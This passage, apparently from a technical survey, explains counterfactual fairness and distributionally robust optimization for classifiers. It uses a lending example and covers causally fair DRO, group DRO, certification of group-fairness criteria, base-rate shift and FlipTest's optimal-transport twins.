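worst-case loss = min over λ ≥ 0 of { λδᵖ + average over people of max over a and Δ of [ℓ(h(v_{a,Δ}), y) − λ‖Δ‖ᵖ] }.

Here v_{a,Δ} is the version of the person in group a after the background terms have changed by Δ, and p is the order of the Wasserstein distance. As in SenSR's formula, λ is the penalty per unit of cost, but changing the group carries no penalty. As δ shrinks to zero, λ can grow without limit, so the penalty rules out any change in the background terms and only the twin loss remains.

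The theorem holds for any starting distribution and any loss that has a finite average and is upper semicontinuous, meaning that it does not jump downward as a limit is reached.

### Why a fair predictor is optimal at every radius

The replacement argument for the twin loss extends to any radius. Take any predictor h and its fair replacement h̃, which gives everybody the prediction that h would give to their version in group r. Consider any distribution Q in the ball, and let Q_r be the distribution in which each record in Q has been replaced with its version in group r. These replacements do not change any distances, so Q_r is in the ball too. The loss of h̃ under Q equals the loss of h under Q_r, which is at most the worst-case loss of h. Since this is true for every Q,

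worst-case loss of h̃ ≤ worst-case loss of h.

So if any predictor achieves the smallest worst-case loss, some counterfactually fair predictor does too. For a fair predictor, the choice of group makes no difference, so the lender's problem reduces to ordinary Wasserstein DRO on the background terms. In this setting, the two demands we began with coincide at the optimum.

As before, the argument assumes that each record determines the person's background terms, that the outcome stays with the person, and that the model class contains h̃. It also assumes that swapping a record for its twin does not change its distance from any other record. It does not require linearity, a particular loss or the duality theorem. In a linear causal model, the class of linear predictors that use A contains h̃, because h̃ only adds a multiple of A and a constant. As with the twin loss, a predictor that ties for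 the minimum or comes close to it may still be unfair.

### Linear predictors

For linear models, Ehyaei and colleagues solve the inner maximization exactly. The lender's predictor can be written in terms of A and U:

t₀ + tA·A + tX·X = t₀ + (tA + 2tX)·A + tX·U.

Under absolute error and the 1-Wasserstein distance, their theorem gives

worst-case loss = twin loss + δ|tX|.

The adversary can reach this figure by showing the model the worse version of each applicant and then moving U by δ in the direction that increases the error. No other strategy does better, because a unit change in U changes the prediction by |tX|.

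We can separate the effect of unfairness more clearly. Let g = tA + 2tX be the difference between twins' predictions. The larger of two absolute errors is the error of the midpoint between the predictions plus half the distance between them. Therefore

worst-case loss = E|Y − m(U)| + |g|/2 + δ|tX|,

where m(U) = t₀ + g/2 + tX·U is the average of the twins' predictions. By adjusting t₀ and tA, the lender can reduce g to zero without changing either of the other terms. The best linear predictor is therefore counterfactually fair at every radius.

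| Predictor | Ordinary loss | Worst case, δ = 0 | Worst case, δ = 0.1 | Worst case, δ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.80 | 2.17 | 2.27 | 2.67 |
| U + 1 | 1.17 | 1.17 | 1.27 | 1.67 |
| 0.79U + 1 | 1.18 | 1.18 | 1.26 | 1.57 |
| 1 for everyone | 1.40 | 1.40 | 1.40 | 1.40 |

The predictor U + 1 is best at radius zero. At δ = 0.1, the lender does slightly better by reducing the weight on U to 0.79. Once δ reaches about 0.44, predicting 1 for everyone is best.

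If A could take any value on an unbounded scale, as when SenSR treats it as a continuous number, the worst-case loss would be finite only for counterfactually fair predictors, those with tA + 2tX = 0. Under the theorem, this equation then becomes a constraint, and the ordinary loss replaces the twin loss. With two groups there is no such constraint. The predictor X has a finite worst-case loss, and the lender rejects it only because a fair predictor has a smaller worst-case loss. If training stops early, the lender may therefore end up with an unfair predictor.

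The general theorem covers any linear causal model. The term |tX| becomes the size of the predictor's coefficients on the background terms, measured in the dual of the norm that defines the distance. When the loss is a p-th power, such as squared error with p = 2, the formula is

worst-case loss = ((twin loss)^{1/p} + δ × size of the coefficients)ᵖ.

For U + 1 under squared error, the worst-case loss is (√2 + δ)². SenSR's budget of 0.004 in the earlier example corresponds to δ = √0.02 ≈ 0.141, which gives a worst-case loss of 2.42, as before.

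A second theorem covers other losses with a bounded slope, including the logistic and Huber losses, when p = 1. The penalty is the product of δ, the steepest slope of the loss, and the size of the coefficients. The logistic loss approaches its steepest slope only when a prediction is badly wrong, so the worst-case distribution comes from moving a tiny share of people very far. A small radius therefore does not restrict the adversary to small or plausible changes. If the background terms have natural limits, the formula can overstate the worst case.

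### Nonlinear models and adversarial training

When the causal equations or the predictor are nonlinear, Ehyaei and colleagues give an approximation for small δ and p of at least 2:

worst-case loss ≈ twin loss + δ × (average over people of max over a of ‖sₐ‖_*^q)^{1/q}.

Here sₐ is the rate at which the loss for the person's version in group a changes with the background terms, ‖·‖_* is the dual norm, and 1/p + 1/q = 1. The error is of order δ². The approximation requires the background terms to be bounded, and the loss and causal equations to be twice differentiable in the features other than A. For U + 1 with squared error and δ = 0.141, it gives 2.40, while the exact value is 2.42.

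In general the formula is only an upper bound, although Ehyaei and colleagues state it as an equality up to that error. It uses the steepest slope among all of a person's versions, but for a small change in the background terms, usually only the version with the largest loss matters. Suppose everyone's actual record has a loss of 1 whatever the value of U, while the twin's loss starts at 0 and rises by 1 for each unit increase in U. With p = 2 and δ = 0.1, the formula gives 1.1, but the adversary can achieve only 1.0025, by moving 0.25% of people two units each. An upper bound is still safe to train on, but it can make the model more cautious than the radius requires.

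The formula also helps explain CAPIFY, the earlier training method of Ehyaei and colleagues, which penalizes the twin loss and the size of the gradient. The approximation has the same two parts but averages the gradient differently.

A further result connects causally fair DRO with adversarial training on individual records. An adversary takes K copies of each of the N records, moves the copies within a shared budget, and replaces each with its worst twin. Suppose the losses at any two records differ by at most Ld^p + M, where d is the distance between the records and L and M are constants. Then the largest loss this adversary can cause falls short of the DRO worst case by at most (LD + M)/(NK), where D does not depend on K. The constant M is essential because twins can have different losses even though the distance between them is zero.

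With many records, even one copy of each gives a close approximation. Apart from the twins, the main difference from ordinary adversarial training is that all records share one budget.

### When the lender has to estimate the causal model

The example so far assumes the lender knows that group membership adds exactly two points to the score. In practice the lender would estimate this number, and errors in the estimate change who counts as a twin. With 400 applicants split equally between the groups, the difference between the groups' average scores has a standard error of 0.1. A lender who estimates 1.9 instead of 2 may choose X − 1.9A, which gives true twins predictions that differ by 0.1.

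Ehyaei and colleagues bound the resulting loss. Suppose that, with probability at least 1 − ε, the estimated distance between any two records is within M_d·N^{−η} of the true distance. The worst-case loss of the trained model, measured in the whole population under the true causal model, then exceeds the best achievable worst-case loss by at most

N^{−1/2}·[c₀ + c₁δ^{1−p} + c₃√(log(2/ε))] + c₂δ^{1−p}N^{−η},

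with probability at least 1 − 2ε. The constant c₀ measures the complexity of the model class, c₁ and c₂ grow with the diameter of the feature space and the steepness of the loss, and c₃ depends on the largest possible loss. The number η describes how quickly the lender learns the causal model. In the lending example η is 1/2, so four times as much data halves the whole bound. If η were 1/4, the last term would need sixteen times as much data to halve.

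Unlike SenSR's bound, this one covers training over a class that includes unfair predictors such as X, because it limits the loss's rate of change only with respect to the background terms, with A held fixed.

The bound assumes that the estimated distance approaches the true one as the data grow. To ensure this, Ehyaei and colleagues assume an additive noise model, in which each feature equals a function of its causes plus an independent background term. This model excludes hidden confounding, in which an unrecorded variable affects two or more of the recorded ones. If half a point of the two-point gap came from an unrecorded common cause of A and X, group membership would add only 1.5 points. The lender would still estimate 2, however many applicants it observed, and the predictor X − 2A would give twins predictions half a point apart. Ehyaei and colleagues acknowledge that additive noise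 may not capture many real causal relationships.

### Experiments with causally fair DRO

Ehyaei and colleagues tested causally fair DRO with logistic regression on the Adult and COMPAS data and on one synthetic dataset. For the real data, they used sex as the protected attribute and fitted linear causal equations. They compared it with ordinary training, with adversarial training that ignores causal structure, and with a method by Ross and colleagues that trains models so that people can get a favorable decision by making small changes.

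The table gives averages over 100 random seeds. Each cell shows accuracy, then the share of people in the unfair area at radius zero, then the share at radius 0.05, all in percent.

| Data | Ordinary training | Adversarial training | Ross and colleagues' method | Causally fair DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 79, 2, 5 | 79, 4, 6 | 78, 3, 6 | 73, 0, 4 |
| COMPAS | 68, 22, 26 | 67, 16, 20 | 67, 30, 33 | 66, 1, 5 |
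| Synthetic | 69, 38, 40 | 67, 19, 20 | 69, 43, 44 | 66, 3, 4 |

With causally fair DRO, the share of people whose decision differs from their twin's fell from 22% to 1% on COMPAS and from 38% to 3% on the synthetic data, while accuracy fell by only two or three percentage points. The standard deviation across seeds averaged about three points, so the reductions in unfairness are too large to be noise. Adversarial training without a causal model also reduced unfairness on both datasets, but by much less.

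The synthetic data show what the method has to learn. Their equations are

X₁ = 2A + U₁,  X₂ = A − X₁ + U₂,

and the probability of a positive outcome depends on X₁ + X₂, which equals A + U₂. An accurate model adds the two features. A fair one must also subtract A, just as the lender subtracts 2A from the credit score. Accuracy falls because A really does affect the outcome.

On the Adult data the method achieved very little. Ordinary training already gave 98% of people the same decision as their twins. Causally fair DRO raised this to 100% but lowered accuracy by six percentage points, to 73%. Predicting low earnings for everyone would also give all twins the same decision, and it would be more accurate if low earners make up about three quarters of the prepared data, as they do in the full Adult dataset.

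In the CAPIFY experiments, ordinary training on the same dataset left 18% of people in the unfair area. The difference probably comes from the choice of features and causal equations, which also determine what the experiment counts as unfair. In the causal model of Adult used here, sex affects education and working hours but not marital status. Age does not affect marital status either, which is hard to believe. A trained model can use marital status freely and still score zero on unfairness, because a man and his twin have the same marital status.

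Ehyaei and colleagues also measured the share of people whose decision would change after a small change in their background terms, with sex held fixed. At radius 0.05, causally fair DRO reduced this share from 15% to 2% on the synthetic data, but made no difference on COMPAS and raised it from 3% to 4% on Adult. They suggest that the linear equations fit the Adult data poorly.

### Learning the distance without a causal model

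In their paper on learning causal fairness metrics, Ehyaei and colleagues show that a lender without a causal model cannot, in general, learn the distance from data, even with the results of every possible experiment. They use two three-variable models that have the same causal graph and predict the same results for every intervention, but give the same person different counterfactual twins.

The lending model allows a simpler example. Suppose the true equation for the score is not X = 2A + U but

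X = 2A + (1 − 2A)U.

In group 0 the score is still U, and in group 1 it is 2 − U. Since U is symmetric around zero, the scores in each group have the same distribution as before, and no experiment that sets A or X can distinguish the two equations. But the twin of the applicant with A = 0 and X = 1 now has a score of 1 instead of 3, so the twin is the flipped record. The assumption of additive noise rules out the second equation, because A changes the sign of U in it, but we cannot check from the data whether that assumption is right.

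Ehyaei and colleagues therefore propose learning the distance from labeled examples. A label can be the exact distance between two people, whether the two are within a certain radius of each other, or which of two people is closer to a third. A neural network turns each record into a list of numbers that should behave like the background terms, and training adjusts it until distances between these lists match the labels.

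They generated 10,000 examples for each dataset and tested whether the learned distance correctly classified pairs of people as close or not close. On the Adult data with a radius of 0.1, accuracy was 95% with exact distances, 82% with close-or-not labels and 62% with comparisons. At a radius of 0.2, accuracy with comparisons was much higher, at 81%. Specifying the number of background terms for the network improved the results. When only comparisons were available, penalizing correlation between the network's outputs also helped, since background terms should be independent.

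They then used the learned distance to estimate each person's twins and trained classifiers with a version of CAPIFY called ECAPIFY. At a radius of 0.01, ECAPIFY reduced the unfair area about as much as CAPIFY, which had access to the causal model.

These results do not show that a lender could do without causal knowledge. Ehyaei and colleagues took the labels from causal models they had fitted or written themselves, so they already knew the twins. A human judge would need the same knowledge to label the pairs, as with SenSR's groups of comparable records. Ehyaei and colleagues acknowledge that no suitable real dataset exists and that their learning method is not guaranteed to find the right distance. A journal version of the paper appeared in 2025.

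### Ambiguity sets built from causal equations

Causally fair DRO uses the causal model to measure the distance of each move, but it does not restrict the adversary to distributions that the model could produce. *Designing Ambiguity Sets for Distributionally Robust Optimization Using Structural Causal Optimal Transport* (Ehyaei, Farnadi and Samadi, 2025) adds this restriction. Its ambiguity set, the set of distributions from which the adversary chooses, contains only distributions that follow the observed causal equations and have independent background terms. The distribution of each background term may change, but the transport plan must move each term independently of the others.

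For a given radius, this set lies inside the sets from earlier methods that respect only the causal graph, and those sets lie inside the ordinary Wasserstein ball. In the lending model, the graph shows only that A affects X, so a set based on the graph may include a population in which group membership adds three points to the score. The set based on the equations keeps the effect at two points. The adversary can lower U for everybody but not for group 0 alone, since U would then depend on A.

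The smaller, equation-based set makes the worst case less pessimistic. Ehyaei and colleagues simulated a model in which age affects education and compared the worst-case averages of several functions. For the squared difference between the two variables, the graph-based set gave a worst case 5.5% higher than the equation-based set at a radius of 0.1, and 29.6% higher at 0.4. For their sum, the two worst cases differed by about 1% at 0.4.

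The restriction also reduces the radius that the lender needs. With many features, the radius of an ordinary ball that contains the true distribution with high confidence can shrink only at a rate of about N^{−1/d}, where N is the sample size and d is the number of features. With ten features, halving the radius takes about 1,000 times as much data. If the causal equations hold and each background term is a single number, the lender can estimate the distribution of each term separately and combine them. For the 1-Wasserstein distance, the radius then shrinks at a rate of N^{−1/2} whatever the number of features, so four times as much data halves it. This gain requires the background terms to be independent, because the method combines one person's term for age with another person's term for education.

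The restricted distance is hard to compute, so Ehyaei and colleagues also propose a relaxed version. It allows any transport plan but adds a penalty for plans in which the background terms move together. With no penalty, this is the ordinary Wasserstein distance, and it approaches the restricted distance as the weight of the penalty grows. They prove that small errors in the estimated causal equations cause only small errors in the relaxed distance.

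They present these sets as a general tool and do not test them on fairness. The restriction has a disadvantage for counterfactual fairness. Suppose the lender adopted it, kept the transport cost between twins at zero, and left each applicant's outcome fixed. The adversary could swap any share of each group for their twins, but it could not select the applicants whose twins have larger errors, because A must change independently of everything else. For the predictor X under squared error, swapping everybody gives a loss of 5, while the twin loss is 5.33. If another predictor did worse on half of the twins and better by the same amount on the other half, no such swap would raise its average loss, so training against this adversary would leave the unfairness in place.

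## Robustness to changes in group sizes and group distributions

In causally fair DRO, the adversary can replace anyone with their counterfactual twin without penalty, so the lender does best by treating twins alike. Most research on fairness in changing populations instead penalizes or forbids moving a person to another group. It studies group shift, a change between training and use in group sizes or in the distribution of features within groups. It usually aims to preserve a group criterion, such as demographic parity or equalized odds, or to keep losses low in every group.

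### When nobody can change groups

Suppose any change to A or Y has infinite transport cost, and changing the features from x to x′ costs d(x, x′). Ehyaei, Farnadi and Samadi (2025), in *From Fragile to Certified*, work out what the Wasserstein ball then contains. A transport plan with finite cost never moves anyone out of their combination of group and outcome, so it splits into a separate plan for each combination. A distribution Q is therefore in the ball of radius δ around P exactly when every combination keeps its share of the population and

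sum over (a, y) of P(a, y) · W(Q_{a,y}, P_{a,y})ᵖ ≤ δᵖ,

where P_{a,y} is the distribution of features among people with A = a and Y = y, and W is the p-Wasserstein distance.

The sum weights each group's distance by the group's share of the population, so the adversary can shift small groups farther than large ones. With p = 1 and δ = 0.05, it can shift every member of a 10% group by 0.5, but every member of a 90% group by less than 0.06.

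This adversary cannot move anyone to their twin at any radius, so training against it gives the lender no reason to treat twins alike. With absolute error as the loss, p = 1, and the difference in credit score as d, the worst-case loss of a linear predictor is its ordinary loss plus δ|tX|, the same penalty on the score as in causally fair DRO. The coefficient tA is not penalized, because the adversary cannot change anyone's A. The lender's best response is to reduce tX and set tA = 2 − 2tX, which keeps the average prediction correct in each group.

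| Radius δ | tX | tA | Difference between twins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 0.1 | 0.87 | 0.25 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 0.20 | 1.61 | 2 |
| 0.57 or more | 0 | 2 | 2 |

As the radius grows, the lender relies less on the score and more on group membership. In the last row, each applicant's prediction is their group's average repayment. Twins' predictions differ by 2 at every radius, and the predictor also fails the attribute-flip test at any positive radius.

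### Certifying a group criterion

An adversary who leaves people in their groups is more useful for testing group criteria. Ehyaei and colleagues show that these criteria can be unstable. They trained a classifier once, drew 10,000 samples of 1,000 people each, and recomputed the classifier's fairness measures on each sample. The measures varied widely, especially on HELOC, a dataset of applications for home equity credit.

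*A Distributionally Robust Approach to Fair Classification* (Taskesen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) computes the worst case for equal opportunity, the part of equalized odds that compares approval rates among people who will repay. An adversary can widen a gap in these rates by moving a rejected repayer from the favored group above the approval threshold, or an approved repayer from the other group below it. Each move is measured by that person's distance from the threshold.

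Suppose six applicants in a sample of ten are repayers. The classifier approves three of the four repayers in group 1 and one of the two in group 0, a gap of 25 percentage points. The adversary has two useful moves.

| Move | Distance | Increase in the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Approved repayer in group 0 to below the threshold | 0.2 | 50 points |
| Rejected repayer in group 1 to above the threshold | 0.3 | 25 points |

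A radius of 0.02 allows a total distance of 10 × 0.02 = 0.2. The adversary uses it to move the repayer in group 0, which raises the gap to 75 points. With a radius of 0.05, it can make both moves, and the gap reaches 100 points. If the adversary may also move a fraction of a person's weight, it is always optimal to choose the moves that increase the gap most per unit of distance. The calculation is therefore fast even for large samples, provided the distances to the threshold are known. Taskesen and colleagues suggest this calculation for regulators who have to judge a finished classifier.

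Ehyaei and colleagues extend the method to demographic parity, equalized odds and similar criteria. They call a classifier ε-Wasserstein distributionally fair if its gap is at most ε under every distribution in the ball. For nonlinear classifiers, their algorithm, DRUNE, first finds each person's distance to the decision boundary numerically.

The result depends heavily on whether the adversary's budget limits the change to each score or only the average change. Suppose the lender approves everyone with U of at least 0. This rule is counterfactually fair and approves half of each group, so its demographic parity gap is zero. If the adversary can move each score by at most 0.05, it can raise scores in group 1 and lower them in group 0, opening a gap of 4 points. If 0.05 limits only the average change, the adversary can concentrate on people near the threshold, and the gap reaches about 40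 points. Wang, Nguyen and Hanasusanto (2021), in *Wasserstein Robust Classification with Fairness Constraints*, use the per-person limit to train classifiers for equal opportunity and report a negligible loss of accuracy.

With a per-person limit, Ehyaei and colleagues also derive a simple upper bound:

worst gap ≤ observed gap + (share of people within δ of the boundary) / (share of the smaller group).

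"Counterfactual Fairness and Worst-Case Robustness to Changes in Protected Attributes" concludes that the guarantee is much harder to achieve when one group is small. For the rule U ≥ 0, the exact worst case is 4 points whether the groups are equal or one makes up 5% of applicants. The apparent difficulty comes from the bound, which rises from 8 points to 80. Under an average limit of 0.05, the difficulty is real, and the worst gap rises from about 40 points with equal groups to about 66 with a 5% group, because moving everyone in a small group adds little to the average.

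An auditor has only a sample, so Ehyaei and colleagues also prove that, with high probability, the worst-case gap in a ball around a large enough sample is at least the true gap in the population. The bound holds for every classifier in the class at once, and the smallest radius the theorem allows shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, where N is the sample size. To test the bound, they treated the full HELOC dataset as the population, trained a support vector machine on 1,000 applicants, and repeated the experiment 10,000 times. With a radius of 0.01, the worst-case gap usually exceeded the true one.

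### A finite price for changing groups

If changing a person's group counts as a finite distance κ, a radius of δ lets the adversary switch at most a share δ/κ of the population. Suppose there are four people whose losses would rise by 0, 1, 2 and 5 if switched. Switching a quarter of them adds at most 5/4 = 1.25 to the mean loss, switching half adds at most 1.75, and switching all four adds 2. With κ = 0.4, these switches require radii of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4.

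An adversary that can switch only some applicants can still push the lender toward counterfactual fairness. Suppose that each switch replaces an applicant with their twin but keeps the applicant's outcome, and that the adversary can change nothing else. Consider predictors that lie a fraction k of the way from U + 1 to X, so that twins' predictions differ by 2k. Under squared error, switching an applicant in group 0 raises the loss by 4k(1 − e), so the adversary picks the applicants with the lowest e. In group 1, the sign of e is reversed, so the adversary picks those with the highest e. If the adversary can switch 5% of applicants, the best predictor in this family gives twins predictions that differ by 1.4. The difference falls to 0.9 at 10% and to 0.5 at 15%. From about 21% onward, the best predictor is U + 1, which is counterfactually fair.

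This assumes that κ is the whole cost of reaching the twin. If changes in the credit score also add to the adversary's cost, reaching the flipped record has cost κ and reaching the twin has cost κ + 2. The attribute flip is then the lower-cost attack, and defending against it encourages the lender to ignore A.

Taskesen and colleagues interpret the penalty for changing the recorded attribute as trust in that record. Their classifier doesn't use A, so changing the record affects only which group the person is counted in, not the prediction. They also fix the share of people in each combination of group and outcome, so the adversary has to offset every switch with another.

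They train a logistic regression against this adversary, with a penalty on unfairness. The gap in approval rates is hard to optimize directly, so the penalty uses the gap in the average log probability that the model gives to actual positives. In their experiments, changing a group or an outcome cost 0.5, and each training set had 150 records. Each cell below shows accuracy, then the equal opportunity gap, both in percent.

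| Data | Ordinary logistic regression | With unfairness penalty | With penalty and robustness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug use | 78, 8 | 78, 8 | 78, 3 |
| Adult | 80, 8 | 80, 6 | 79, 6 |
| COMPAS | 65, 25 | 65, 24 | 58, 11 |
| Arrhythmia | 63, 17 | 62, 12 | 61, 7 |

Robustness narrowed the gap by a further 5 to 13 points on three of the four datasets, but did not narrow it on Adult. Accuracy fell by seven points on COMPAS. The gaps had standard deviations of 3 to 8 points, so the smaller improvements could be noise.

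### Corrupted records of the protected attribute

Training data can contain wrong entries for the protected attribute because people misreport it or software guesses missing values. In *Fair Classification with Adversarial Perturbations*, Celis, Mehrotra and Vishnoi (2021) model the worst case of such errors as an adversary who sees the whole training set and changes the attribute in a share η of the records, chosen freely.

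Even when η is small, the adversary can hide a large disparity. Suppose a classifier approves 50 of the 100 people in group 0 and all 900 people in group 1. With η = 5%, the adversary can relabel the 50 rejected people as members of group 1. The records then show approval rates of 100% for group 0 and 95% for group 1, so the classifier looks nearly fair.

Celis and colleagues measure fairness as the ratio of the lowest group rate to the highest. They train on data in which an adversary has changed a share η of the records, and they add a constraint that rules out classifiers whose measured fairness the adversary could distort too much. With enough data, the resulting classifier's accuracy is within 2η of the best fair classifier's, because the adversary can lower the best fair classifier's measured accuracy by at most η and raise a rival's by at most η. The fairness ratio may fall short of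 its target by an amount proportional to η/λ, where λ is a known lower limit on the best fair classifier's performance in every group.

No method can improve much on this. Celis and colleagues prove that no algorithm can guarantee an accuracy less than η below that of the best fair classifier. They also prove that an algorithm whose fairness shortfall is always below η/(20λ) has an accuracy of at most 95% in the hardest cases. If λ can be arbitrarily small, no algorithm has a useful guarantee for both accuracy and fairness.

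Wrong entries also affect counterfactual fairness. If the lender's file lists a member of group 0 as a member of group 1, the predictor X − 2A + 1 gives that applicant a prediction 2 points lower than intended. The unfair predictor X does not use A, so the error does not affect it.

### Changes in group sizes

The survey *Supervised Algorithmic Fairness in Distribution Shifts* (2024) uses the term demographic shift for a change in how common each group is. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, guard against every possible set of group sizes, assuming that the people within each group stay the same. If L_g is the average loss in group g and q_g is the group's share, the overall loss is the sum of q_g·L_g. This weighted average is never larger than the largest L_g, and it equals the largest L_g when everyone belongs to that group.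 Therefore

worst-case loss over all group sizes = max over g of L_g.

Group DRO trains a model to minimize this maximum. Training requires each person's group, but the finished model does not.

Sagawa and colleagues defined groups by combining the label with an attribute correlated with it. On CelebA, a dataset of celebrity photographs, the task was to recognize blond hair. The smallest group, blond men, had 1,387 of the 162,770 training images. The other tasks were to classify birds shown on land or water backgrounds (Waterbirds) and to judge whether one sentence follows from or contradicts another (MultiNLI). Each cell shows average test accuracy, then worst-group accuracy, in percent.

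| Data | Ordinary training | Group DRO | Group DRO, stopped early |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 97.3, 60.0 | 97.4, 76.9 | 93.2, 86.0 |
| CelebA | 94.8, 41.1 | 94.7, 41.1 | 91.8, 88.3 |
| MultiNLI | 82.5, 65.7 | 82.0, 66.4 | 81.4, 77.7 |

Group DRO alone made no difference on CelebA. A large network can fit every training record almost perfectly, so the training loss is near zero in every group and the method has nothing left to improve. The errors appear only on new data. Stopping training early prevents this fit and forces a trade-off between groups. Early stopping without group DRO lowered accuracy in the worst CelebA group to 25.0%.

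When group membership is not recorded, Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, need only a lower limit α on the smallest group's share of the population. Their adversary changes each person's weight, subject to a limit on the chi-square divergence, the average of (new weight / old weight − 1)². If the limit is (1/α − 1)², which is 81 for α = 10%, the adversary can put all the weight on any group at least that large. The worst-case loss is then an upper bound on every group's average loss. This bound may be loose, because the adversary can also put the weight on high-loss people from several groups who have nothing else in common.

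Hashimoto and colleagues wanted to stop a feedback loop in which poorly served users leave, the system gets less data about people like them, and it then serves those who remain even worse. In a simulation with two groups of equal initial size, almost all of one group had left after 500 rounds of ordinary training, while DRO kept accuracy at about 80%. In a test of autocompletion for tweets in African-American English, DRO raised users' median satisfaction from 3.7 to 4.0 out of 5 and the share who would keep using the system from 70% to 85%.

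However, they describe fairness as "fundamentally a causal question" and say that methods like theirs can control only limited aspects of it. They consider their approach unsuitable for decisions about loans, crime or admissions.

Demographic shift affects group fairness criteria differently from losses. If the distribution of people within each group stays the same, so does each group's approval rate, and changing the sizes of the groups cannot create a gap between those rates. *Fairness Transferability Subject to Bounded Distribution Shift* (Chen, Raab and colleagues, 2022) proves this for a broad class of criteria.

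A gap can still appear if some other characteristic becomes more common. Suppose a lender approves 60% of young men, 40% of young women, 40% of older men and 60% of older women. If half the applicants of each sex are young, the approval rate is 50% for both men and women. If that share rises to 80%, the rates become 56% for men and 44% for women.

Giguere, Metevier and colleagues (2022), in *Fairness Guarantees under Demographic Shift*, developed Shifty, a family of algorithms designed to guarantee, with high confidence, that a model will stay fair after demographic shift. Shifty trains candidate models on the original data and selects those that are fair in the new population. *Improving Fair Training under Correlation Shifts* (2023) compares Shifty with a method that adjusts the data before training a new model. On synthetic data and COMPAS, Shifty made an existing fair-training method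 fairer, but training on the adjusted data produced even fairer models, with similar or higher accuracy. The paper attributes the difference to Shifty's reliance on models trained on the old data.

When the distributions within groups change too, Chen and colleagues bound the new disparity by the old disparity plus the sum of L_g·B_g over groups. B_g limits how far group g's distribution can shift, and L_g is the most the disparity can rise per unit of that shift. They compared their bounds with US Census data. Some classifiers trained on a state's 2014 data to predict income were less accurate and further from demographic parity on 2018 data.

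### Changes in base rates

A recession may make defaults more common in one group than in another. *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift* (Asiaee and Aryan, 2026) studies changes in each group's base rate, which in this example is the share of applicants who will repay. It assumes that within each group, the distribution of features stays the same among repayers and among defaulters.

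Under this assumption, equalized odds survives any change in base rates. The classifier approves the same fraction r of repayers and the same fraction f of defaulters in each group as before. Demographic parity depends on the overall approval rate, which in a group with base rate b is

br + (1 − b)f = f + b(r − f).

Suppose r = 0.8 and f = 0.2 in both groups, and half of each group will repay. Both approval rates are then 50%. If the share who will repay falls to 30% in group 0, that group's approval rate falls to 38%, 12 points below group 1's, although the classifier has not changed.

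Asiaee and Aryan prove that a useful classifier can satisfy demographic parity both before and after the change only by coincidence. If the approval rates are equal at base rates (b₀, b₁) and again at (b₀′, b₁′), subtracting one equation from the other gives

(b₀′ − b₀)(r₀ − f₀) = (b₁′ − b₁)(r₁ − f₁).

This holds if the classifier cannot distinguish repayers from defaulters in either group. Otherwise, the changes in base rates must match exactly. If r − f is the same in both groups, the base rates must change by the same number of percentage points.

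They prove a similar result for predictive parity, which requires approved applicants to be equally likely to repay in both groups. In the example, 80% of approved applicants in group 0 repay before the change and 63% afterward. The odds that an approved applicant repays are (b/(1 − b)) × (r/f), so predictive parity can still hold only if the overall odds of repayment, b/(1 − b), change by the same factor in both groups.

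When base rates varied in synthetic data, the equalized odds gap stayed near 0.03, while the demographic parity gap grew from almost zero to more than 0.2. To restore parity, Asiaee and Aryan estimate the new base rates from unlabeled data, correct the model's probabilities, and choose new thresholds for each group. In one test on the Adult data, this reduced the parity gap from 0.189 to 0.013 and lowered accuracy from 84.6% to 82.1%. On synthetic data, it reduced the parity gap from 0.106 to 0.020 but raised the equalized odds gap from 0.029 to about 0.15. Choosing new thresholds without correcting the probabilities reduced the parity gap nearly as much, to 0.023.

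The assumption of stable features is most plausible when the outcome causes the features, as a disease causes symptoms. In the lending model, the score instead affects repayment. If scores fall in one group, the typical score among its repayers also changes, and equalized odds may fail. Barrainkua, Gordaliza and colleagues (2022), in *A Survey on Preserving Fairness Guarantees in Changing Environments*, note that most shifts in practice combine several kinds of change.

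### Group-shift robustness and counterfactual fairness are independent

The predictor X is as robust to group shift as a predictor can be, but it is not counterfactually fair. Under squared error, its loss is 1 in both groups, so its average loss is 1 whatever the group sizes. The loss stays at 1 even if the distribution of U changes within a group, as long as Y = X + e still holds. No predictor has a smaller loss in either group, so group DRO selects X.

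Counterfactual fairness also does not imply robustness to group shift. Every counterfactually fair predictor in the lending model is a function of U. If a share p of applicants belongs to group 1, the best such predictor is the average repayment given U, which is U + 2p. Its loss is 1 + 4p² in group 0 and 1 + 4(1 − p)² in group 1. With 90% of applicants in group 1, the lender chooses U + 1.8 and has a loss of 4.24 in group 0. If group 1's share then falls to 10%, the average loss nearly triples.

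| Predictor | Difference between twins | Loss in group 0 | Loss in group 1 | Average loss, 90% in group 1 | Average loss, 10% in group 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| U + 1.8 | 0 | 4.24 | 1.04 | 1.36 | 3.92 |
| U + 1 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The predictor U + 1.8 becomes less accurate after the group shares reverse, but it remains counterfactually fair because a person's twins depend on the causal equations, not on how many people are in each group.

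The predictor U + 1 is counterfactually fair and has the same average loss whatever the group sizes. When 90% of applicants are in group 1, minimizing the average twin loss does not give U + 1, because the best counterfactually fair predictor is then U + 1.8. The lender can instead compute the average twin loss separately for each group and minimize the larger one. By the same replacement argument as before, a counterfactually fair predictor attains the minimum, and here it is U + 1. While group 1 still makes up 90% of applicants, using U + 1 instead of U + 1.8 raises the average loss from 1.36 to 2.

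## Optimal transport maps in place of causal counterfactuals

A lender can use a predictor such as U + 1 only if it can compute each applicant's U, which requires a causal model. Optimal transport can construct twins without a causal model. Wasserstein DRO uses transport costs to set the size of the ball that limits the adversary, but the lender can also use the transport plan itself. The plan that turns the distribution of group 0 into that of group 1 at the lowest total transport cost pairs each member of group 0 with one or more members of group 1, and the lender can treat these counterparts as twins. A plan that gives each person a single counterpart is called a transport map.

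### FlipTest

*FlipTest* (Black, Yeom and Fredrikson, 2019) uses optimal transport maps to audit classifiers. Despite its name, the method differs from the attribute-flip test. To audit a hiring model, for example, the auditor maps each woman to a male counterpart. The map changes the women's features as little as possible in total, while giving the counterparts the same distribution of features as the men in the data. The auditor then compares the model's decisions for each woman and her counterpart. The women whose counterparts get a different decision form the flipset, whether the model hires only the woman or only her counterpart.

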